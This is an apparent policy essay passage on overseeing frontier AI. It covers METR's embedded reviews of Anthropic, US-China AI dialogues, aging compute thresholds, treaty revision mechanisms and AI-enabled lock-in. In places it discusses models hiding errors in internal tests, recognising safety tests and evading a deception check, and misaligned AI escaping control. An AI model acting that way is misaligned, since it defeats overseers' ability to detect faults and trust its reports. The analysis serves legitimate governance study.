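Anthropic had the strongest formal powers over the second review but used none of them, probably because the reviewers had seen little that a rival could exploit. In the third review, they saw much more but were allowed to publish much less of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, the danger that worried Bostrom. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, but outside scientists can't check METR's reasoning as Cotra would like.

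Reviewers also create a security risk, because an attacker who can't get into an AI company may target its evaluators instead. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. Now that METR's staff have access similar to that of an AI company's employees, a successful attack could do more damage.

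### Who should choose the reviewers

Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that inspection without such power does not work. He also expects differences in pay to undermine it. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who works alongside its staff for a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If the company's backers match its engineers' pay, the evaluators will depend on people who want the company to succeed. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

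In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. METR has disclosed both facts. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to withdraw.

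Some of METR's own statements support these critics. Because it needs good relations with the four companies in its early 2026 study, METR let them leave silently and did not contest every redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A company can influence its reviewers without censoring them if it can end the arrangement.

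METR has nevertheless published findings critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said that the company's February risk report did not show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. This review and the one about the early-warning threshold show that reviewers a company has chosen can still find and report its mistakes, but not that they could make it stop.

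Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it. That independence will be hard to maintain as evaluation becomes a business. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it could lose work if one of its findings delayed a popular model. Anthropic admits in the announcement that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

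In November Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop companies from withdrawing when a review goes badly, which would answer part of Karpf's objection. It would also need to specify who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. One solution comes from American bank regulation, where the agency that supervises national banks charges them fees but appoints its own examiners, so a bank can't replace a strict one.

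But government control would not guarantee openness. In August 2026 the White House was about to brief companies on a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials would not say whether they planned to publish it. If the government treated reviewers' findings as national security secrets, the public might learn even less than it does from METR's redacted reports.

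A foreign rival would have even less reason to trust reviewers chosen by the American government or an American company. Evidence that Chinese experts could check themselves would be more convincing, and might reassure Beijing that an American company was holding back. But the evidence Anthropic redacted in November was about how quickly its research was speeding up, and publishing it might have given China a reason to hurry.

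## How AI agreements and thresholds age

American reviewers inside an American company can do little to reassure China. Reassurance requires an agreement between the two governments that stays useful as the technology changes. Some agreements are so vague that no new model could make them obsolete. Others set a number, such as a limit on training computation, which becomes less meaningful as developers learn to get more capability from less computation.

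### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, held a summit in May 2026 that produced the slogan "constructive strategic stability". *A Summit of Equals*, by William Reinsch of CSIS, reports that there was no joint statement and that talks on AI safety protocols seem to have begun without reaching an agreement. It suggests reading the slogan as "don't rock the boat", because both countries wanted time to deal with other problems.

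The slogan requires nothing of AI developers, but it has influenced how China describes later talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesperson called the US-China AI dialogue "integral" to a relationship of strategic stability. A dialogue that exists partly to keep relations calm may avoid awkward subjects, such as faults in either country's leading models.

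Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during a round of trade talks. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published similar summaries of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the summaries, which say the governments would "exchange views" on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

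Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That definition would leave out many cases of misalignment. If a company found that a model was hiding its errors in internal tests, this might not yet threaten national security, but a warning could help developers in both countries look for the same fault.

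Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that, in their AI safety talks, China and the United States wanted a shared view of major risks, including AI agents that escape control. But after the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase covers what people do with AI but not what a misaligned system might do by itself.

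The most detailed plan for the November exchange came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. Wallstreetcn carried the article as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). Under the plan, the two governments would discuss what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without reports, nobody could build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. Such rules would bring misalignment into the arrangement for the first time.

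It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but Bessent's account the next day covered military AI and trade, and did not mention a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the exchange as due that month. The article, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

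The Shenzhen meeting produced a pledge on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it in two ways. In one, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which might leave an AI free to choose individual targets once an operation was under way. Both versions go further than Xi and President Joe Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

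The pledge could prevent a disaster if a misaligned system recommended an attack and an officer had the time and information to refuse. It would do less if the system also chose what the officer saw. As armed forces use AI for more of their analysis, officers could comply with the pledge while understanding less of what they approve.

| Arrangement | What it requires | What it covers of misalignment |
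|---|---|---|
| "Constructive strategic stability" (May) | Nothing specific on AI | Nothing |
| Dialogue (September) | Talks about risks and benefits | Whatever the two governments choose to raise |
| Incident channel (September) | A means of contact, with no published duty to use it | Possibly serious loss of control, if both sides count it as an incident |
| Military pledge (November) | Human involvement in some or all military decisions | Nothing about how developers train or test models |

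None of the four arrangements needs a revision procedure, because the governments can reinterpret them whenever they like. The arrangements may still make war less likely. For example, a working channel would let one country ask whether a strange cyberattack was deliberate. But the arrangements give neither country much reason to expect safer models from the other.

### How a fixed compute threshold decays

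A compute threshold is far more precise, because anyone who knows how much computation a developer used can tell whether the rule applies. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, as developers find better algorithms and training methods.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At the estimated rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26/6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, after three years.

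That reduction changes who can build the model and how easily inspectors can find them. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, which takes a large data centre. A run of 4.6 × 10^23 would need only about 130 chips for the same time, which would fit in one room.

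| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 2.0 years |

Sixfold is an average, and the gain may be smaller for developers with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help more at larger scales, so progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. If that remains true, it will take longer for 130 chips to be enough. However, small developers can use distillation to skip much of the work.

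A threshold of 10^26 training operations would already miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high, so outsiders who relied on them would have put some models on the wrong side of the threshold. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for thousands of experiments as well as the final training run, and a limit on the size of each run does not restrict those experiments.

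Thresholds can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10^26 operations, and some of these models will be far behind the frontier. A government that wants to watch only the few leading developers should raise its threshold over time. But it should lower the threshold if it wants to watch every model able to help build a biological weapon, because that capability takes less computation each year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using computation only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. An error then does less harm, provided regulators can also examine models the filter missed.

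### What current laws allow regulators to change

Existing laws differ more in how officials can revise them than in the numbers they set.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The state legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
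| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Department of Commerce, until the order's repeal in January 2025 |

The European law is the best protected against becoming outdated. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. The law also lists better algorithms as a reason to revise the threshold. California's law has no comparable way to add a single model. If one of the Claude models that Kaplan describes stayed below 10^26 operations even after fine-tuning, Anthropic would not have to publish the safety report that the law requires for each new frontier model, although it could publish one anyway.

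The American order was the easiest to update and the shortest-lived. Officials could have adjusted its threshold without a vote in Congress, but President Trump could also revoke the whole order without one, and he did so on his first day back in office. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on an American promise would consider both facts.

### A treaty that halts development

The draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under monitoring. Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

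At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden group of chips could not quickly break the main limit. But the limits were already aging when the draft appeared. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run of 10^24 operations could match an earlier run of 10^26 after about two years and seven months.

The draft therefore also restricts research. It would forbid work that advances towards superintelligence, such as the search for more efficient training algorithms. It would also forbid work that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods of training a model across many scattered sites. If the ban cut the yearly gain from 6 times to 1.5 times, the limit would last more than 11 years instead of less than three. The treaty depends on this ban, which is also its hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips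 but a new algorithm may be known only to a few people.

Some safety research would probably fall under the ban too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research. It then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An official reviewing a proposal for similar work today could reasonably call it either a safety method or an advance in capability. Research into why models behave as they do is hard to classify for the same reason, since it may reveal ways to train them more cheaply.

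Other safety work could continue. Researchers could test and study existing models, and the draft lets its technical body make exceptions to the computing limits for safety evaluations and for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A developer that needed a large run to remove a dangerous fault would have to ask that body for an exception. Los Alamos also had to seek permission for its small experiments during the test moratorium, but it had no standing body to ask.

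Supervised by an executive council, that body could also change the computing limits and the definition of forbidden research without waiting for governments to negotiate a new treaty. This is the draft's best way to keep its rules from becoming outdated. It also gives the body a great deal of power, because changing the definition could ban a line of research in every member country. American officials would probably object. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

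MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that further advances could make it less effective, and said the political will for it did not yet exist. Developers have since had another year to improve their methods, so negotiators starting from the draft would need to check every number in it.

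### Limits on speed instead of size

Dario Amodei's proposal for American legislation would allow more development. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could also block a training run it considered too risky.

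Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective over time, but they don't shorten a 60-day waiting period. The wait would give researchers time to test a new model before it could influence its successor. In a race, waiting would also put a developer at less of a disadvantage if every competitor had to do the same.

The rule limits the number of steps but not their size. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could take four to six steps a year. If each new model doubled the pace of research, research would be 16 to 64 times as fast by the end of the year. A wait that had once been long enough to check a model might then be too short. The rule also depends on what counts as "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last. Regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, and developers already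 struggle to design tests that models do not recognise as tests.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei's plan rests on a premise he asserts but does not try to show, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Anthropic stays in the lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thinks that even its best practices are far from adequate. If so, a speed limit would only delay the problem. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks instead called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written with the leading companies' help would protect them from competitors.

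Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. That would also allow a state to respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. A federal law that overrode the states would freeze the rules, much as an international treaty can.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls are meant to preserve a lead that gives American companies time for testing, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. It is less certain that China will cooperate while the United States restricts its supply of chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that this competition would not affect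 the military pledge. It could have a greater effect on a deal to limit training, because China would have to give up some of the computing power that the export controls already make scarce.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject binding limits altogether. Even within one country, they argue, people disagree about what an "aligned" model is, so rivals with different values have little chance of agreeing. Checking compliance would probably require access to models, data and code, which neither states nor companies are likely to give. They expect rivals to cheat and to use any American restraint to catch up. Their objection about values applies strongly to a treaty on what AI should say or whom it should serve, but less to a rule that developers must be able to shut a model down, since Chinese and American officials can both want that without sharing political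 views.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

Countries can update an international agreement as science advances without negotiating a new one each time. They have done this for decades with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members must review the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts.

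Members can then make an "adjustment", which speeds up the reduction of a chemical already on the treaty's list. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. No parliament has to ratify the change, which takes effect about six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it.

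The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Members used the procedure in 1990 to require a full phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring that deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate, and that amendment came into force in 2019.

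An AI agreement could make the same distinction. A technical body could lower a compute threshold through an adjustment, while a new kind of rule, such as a limit on a company's internal use of AI, would need an amendment. This would help when rules become outdated in ways that negotiators can foresee, but less if the danger shifted to something the treaty doesn't cover, as it would if models started to gain most of their ability after training.

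The ozone treaty also had advantages that AI agreements lack. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage every year, whereas a given amount of computation produces more capable AI over time. Companies had found substitutes for many of the chemicals, so tighter limits cost them less than they had feared. And a two-thirds vote can't change an agreement between two countries, because either can refuse.

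Two rivals could get around that veto by agreeing on the changes in advance. A treaty might state that its threshold will fall sixfold every year unless both governments decide otherwise. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too strict after three years. If it grew tenfold, the threshold would be almost five times too loose. A yearly review would catch the error before it exceeded a factor of two. The governments would have to agree on how to measure efficiency, but they could argue about that before either knew which side a correction would favour.

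The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another model, in which changes to its list of chemicals can pass without a vote if no member objects within 90 days. Its members first expanded the list in November 2019, adding the Novichok nerve agents 20 months after attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Even a simplified procedure can therefore be slow when a powerful member feels accused. At the estimated sixfold yearly gain, AI algorithms would become about 20 times as efficient in 20 months.

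An expiry clause deals with outdated terms by ending the agreement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. This gives each side a regular chance to ask for better terms without seeming to want to leave. But if relations are bad when the date arrives, the agreement may lapse without a replacement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by keeping the old limits in force while members negotiate new ones.

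### Why rivals may want rules that are hard to change

Officials who can easily tighten a rule may also be able to loosen it just as easily. If the United States closed data centres because it expected China to respect a limit for ten years, it would not want a committee to be able to double that limit next spring. States accept limits partly so that they can predict what a rival will be able to do, and every power to revise those limits makes this harder to predict.

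Revision also gives each side a new chance to seek an advantage. Suppose one country has more chips and the other has better algorithms. Lowering the limit on computation would hurt the first country more, so its officials will suspect any expert who recommends it. The experts may fail to persuade them even if they are right about the danger.

Negotiators could answer part of this objection by making it easy to tighten a limit and hard to loosen it. Each side would then know the most that its rival could ever build. This rule would help stability, but it could sometimes make AI less safe. A developer might have to exceed the limit to replace a faulty model, and it would need to persuade its rival first. The treaty could allow for such repairs by setting aside a fixed amount of computation that the developer could use only while inspectors from both countries watched. But a government that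 feared for its secrets might refuse those terms and keep using the faulty model.

How easy a rule should be to change depends on what it controls. Rules about how a country reports incidents or tests models can change often, because a mistake in them gives neither side a sudden military advantage. Changes to limits on how much a country can build need more notice and stricter approval. Similarly, New START let a joint commission revise technical procedures without a new ratification, but not change the number of weapons each side was allowed.

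### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals also need shared evidence before they can agree that a limit is out of date. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine which kinds of safety research rivals could safely do together. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to cause harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. The severity of these risks depends on the area of research, so Bucknall and colleagues reject any general answer about whether cooperation is safe.

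Verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rival countries. Both countries need to trust a device that checks compliance, and each is more likely to trust one that its own engineers helped to design. A protocol for reporting incidents or running safety tests can also be useful without either country seeing the other's models. These are judgements about the technology rather than trial results, but they fit Jeffrey Ding's finding that the United States could share the idea of a simple nuclear lock far more easily than a complex safety system.

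The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would fall partly within this safer area. American and Chinese experts could agree on how to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and each country could then run the check at home. Sharing the exact questions from a test of biological weapons skills would be riskier, because they might reveal what knowledge a weapon-maker needs. A developer could also train its model on the questions, and the test would then no longer be a valid measure of the model's skills.

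## Whether entrenched power can still correct mistakes

When two rivals must both approve any change to an agreement, either can block a correction that the other thinks necessary. An authority without rivals would need nobody's consent, so it could end a race by ordering developers to stop, and could replace a bad safety rule as soon as it found a better one. But if it preferred to keep the bad rule, nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

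### Why one authority might be safer

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control important matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Any of them could solve problems that independent states struggle to solve together, including arms races.

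A later paper, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a stronger reason to want such an authority. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a weapon even when certain to be caught, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people.

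Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments gain far greater powers of control. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. To be safe from most technologies that could cause this, states would need to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing a catastrophe. The world would also need an institution that could make states cooperate even when their vital security interests were at stake. Bostrom calculates that constantly monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

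One careful AI developer can do little about this kind of danger if careless ones follow. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. An authority that allowed only one to continue would reduce that chance to 5 percent.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to create such an authority if they waited until they needed it. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With some inventions, the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and does not conclude that the world should build a system of total surveillance. He says little about the drawbacks of strong government because he considers them well known.

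### What a world without rivals loses

His earlier paper describes some of those drawbacks. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. It may also get better technology from abroad, and its reformers can point to countries that are doing well. None of this can happen under a singleton. In the later paper, Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure", because a bad one might forbid the experiments that would show people a better way.

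The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If the Soviet government had ruled the whole world, party members would have had no freer countries to compare their own with.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep different societies within it, so that people could still compare results. It could also design its surveillance so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it. These safeguards would help with honest mistakes, but they offer less protection against rulers who want to remove them, since a singleton by definition can defeat any internal challenge.

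### How AI could preserve an early mistake

Most regimes eventually change because rulers die, officials disobey or foreigners intervene. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. (Forethought researches the transition to advanced AI.) They define lock-in as an event after which some important, previously uncertain feature of the long-term future is largely settled. They argue that AGI would make it possible to lock in many different goals, but say much less about whether anyone would choose to.

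An institution that wanted to last would begin by preserving its goals. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology invented since. An institution could instead store an AI system that understood its founders' aims and consult it about each new case. To protect the system from random damage, it could keep several copies and use whatever version of the data most of them shared. If each copy of a piece of data independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies would be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

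The institution would then need loyal servants. It would give the work of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup, to AI systems aligned with its goals. Alignment might be easier for an institution with no competitors, because it could use slow and expensive methods. But an AI system has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. To prevent this, the institution could restart the original version and have it check the newer ones, or reset its systems often. If it feared change enough, it could forbid new technology and new philosophical ideas.

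The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. If it had copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe could destroy it. An asteroid impact that blocked out the sun would ruin harvests, but AI systems could keep running on nuclear power. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. According to the paper, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. That is nearly $90,000 a year per person, more than 600 times the price in Bostrom's example, though the price of computing keeps falling and less surveillance might be enough. This part of the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

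Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and survival solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, but think an institution could probably prevent almost all drift if it tried hard enough.

The same protections would also preserve a mistake. Suppose the founders require every new model to pass a certain test for deception, and models later learn to recognise the test. If a newer AI system proposes replacing the test, the original system, which has never detected a model cheating on it, may take the proposal as a sign that the newer system's goals have drifted. It may then reset the newer system, which would erase the evidence that the test no longer works.

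An institution could avoid this by staying open to a few kinds of change that the paper says might be good, such as changes made by democratic vote. Its AI systems would then have to obey a vote even if the founders would have hated the result. If the first systems were misaligned, votes might not matter. According to the paper, a failure to solve alignment would be more likely to leave misaligned AI in charge than to return the world to ordinary politics.

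### Whether temporary power becomes permanent

A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later one, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10 percent, they would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods.

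MacAskill adds that lock-in does not require a world government. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, as in *AI 2027*. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had. A dictator might not need to repress anyone either. Most new beings might be AI systems, and the dictator could design them to approve of the regime, so that even free speech would produce little criticism.

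The usual objection is that history has always kept changing, so the effects of any one event eventually fade. MacAskill's better reply is that specific causes of change, such as death and disobedience, could disappear. He also compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but it gives no reason to think that AI will end it.

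How much each cause matters is uncertain, though. Caplan thinks leadership succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and his co-authors also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to entrench a dictator, and control over soldiers and rivals would matter much more.

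People might also decline to bind themselves. The lock-in paper accepts that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of that argument in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, and called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors have since made the case in far more detail, but they are also unsure whether a highly centralised world would be unusually vulnerable to hacking.

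These objections are strongest against claims that entrenchment could last millions of years, but a much shorter period could also harm AI safety. If a government prevented anyone from questioning a faulty alignment method for ten years, and AI systems took over most research and military work in that time, the government might no longer be able to change course when it wanted to.

### What Chinese data show about unrest and surveillance

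Evidence from existing regimes can test parts of this argument. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a database of news reports that included 9,267 incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

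It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because officials buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that normally favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The firms that won the contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after a contract than before it.

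The link from unrest to technology purchases is better supported than the estimated effect of those purchases on later protest. That estimate is indirect, because areas that bought more technology may also have differed in other ways, such as how they used their police. Counts based on news reports may also miss protests that the authorities kept out of the news.

The study supports the claim that a government can use AI to reduce pressure from its citizens, and that this can strengthen the industry that supplies the technology. It does not show that the Chinese government became harder to replace or made worse decisions. Facial recognition is also a much weaker tool than the loyal AGI that Finnveden and his co-authors describe. A protest alerts a government to a problem and gives it a reason to act. If police can stop protests more easily than officials can deal with the grievances behind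 them, the government may lose both the warning and the reason to act.

### How an inflexible rule worsened a famine

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in rural China during the famine of 1959 to 1961. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared examined why in "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" (2015). Food production fell by about 15 percent in 1959, but the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. The shortage was therefore largely due to how unevenly that food was distributed across regions.

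Regional records show that death rates in the famine years were higher in places that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. Meng, Qian and Yared attribute this to how the government collected grain. It could not easily check local harvests, so it set quotas in advance based on what it expected each region to produce, and took a larger share from the more productive ones. When harvests fell short, it did not adjust the quotas.

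A simplified example shows why this hurt productive regions most. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain, and the government takes everything it expects each region to produce above that.

| | Less productive region | More productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 110 | 200 |
| Quota | 10 | 100 |
| Harvest after a 15 percent fall | 93.5 | 170 |
| Grain left after the quota | 83.5 | 70 |

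The two regions together still grow 263.5 units of food, well above the 200 they need, but people in both go hungry, and hunger is worse in the region with better farmland. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that the inflexible system accounted for roughly a third to two-fifths of the famine's deaths.

The pattern across regions is strong evidence for this mechanism, because a general collapse in farming would not by itself cause more deaths where people grew more food. The estimated share of deaths is less certain because it depends on a model of what people needed and what the government expected. All the regions had the same government, so the study cannot show how a government with elections and a free press would have responded to the same harvest.

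AI might have prevented part of this disaster. With satellite images and automatic crop estimates, officials in Beijing could have learned that the harvest had failed without relying on local reports. A central AI authority could likewise learn of some faults faster than a divided world would. The famine is a better warning about rules that apply everywhere and can't be changed in response to new facts. If every data centre in the world used the same safety test, a flaw in the test would affect them all at once, as the quotas did.

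### One Western AI project in place of several

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines proposals to merge the leading AI projects of the United States and its allies. A single project would give thieves fewer places to attack and could pool resources. Western companies would no longer race against each other. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A faster American project might gain a large enough lead to slow down, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

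Ending the Western race may also bring a smaller gain than it seems. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that teams inside one project can still compete, and that governments could instead regulate several projects. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. A merged project would lose those outside critics. Its own staff might find the same faults, but they would have to report them to the people responsible, and Kantrowitz expected secret projects to defend such errors.

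Forethought's summary of the analysis says it is very unclear whether a single project would be better, with a tentative guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. The analysis is a rough research note, and the guess rests on a judgment about how serious a possible abuse of power is compared with theft and racing. The analysis recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges, which seems sensible given this uncertainty.

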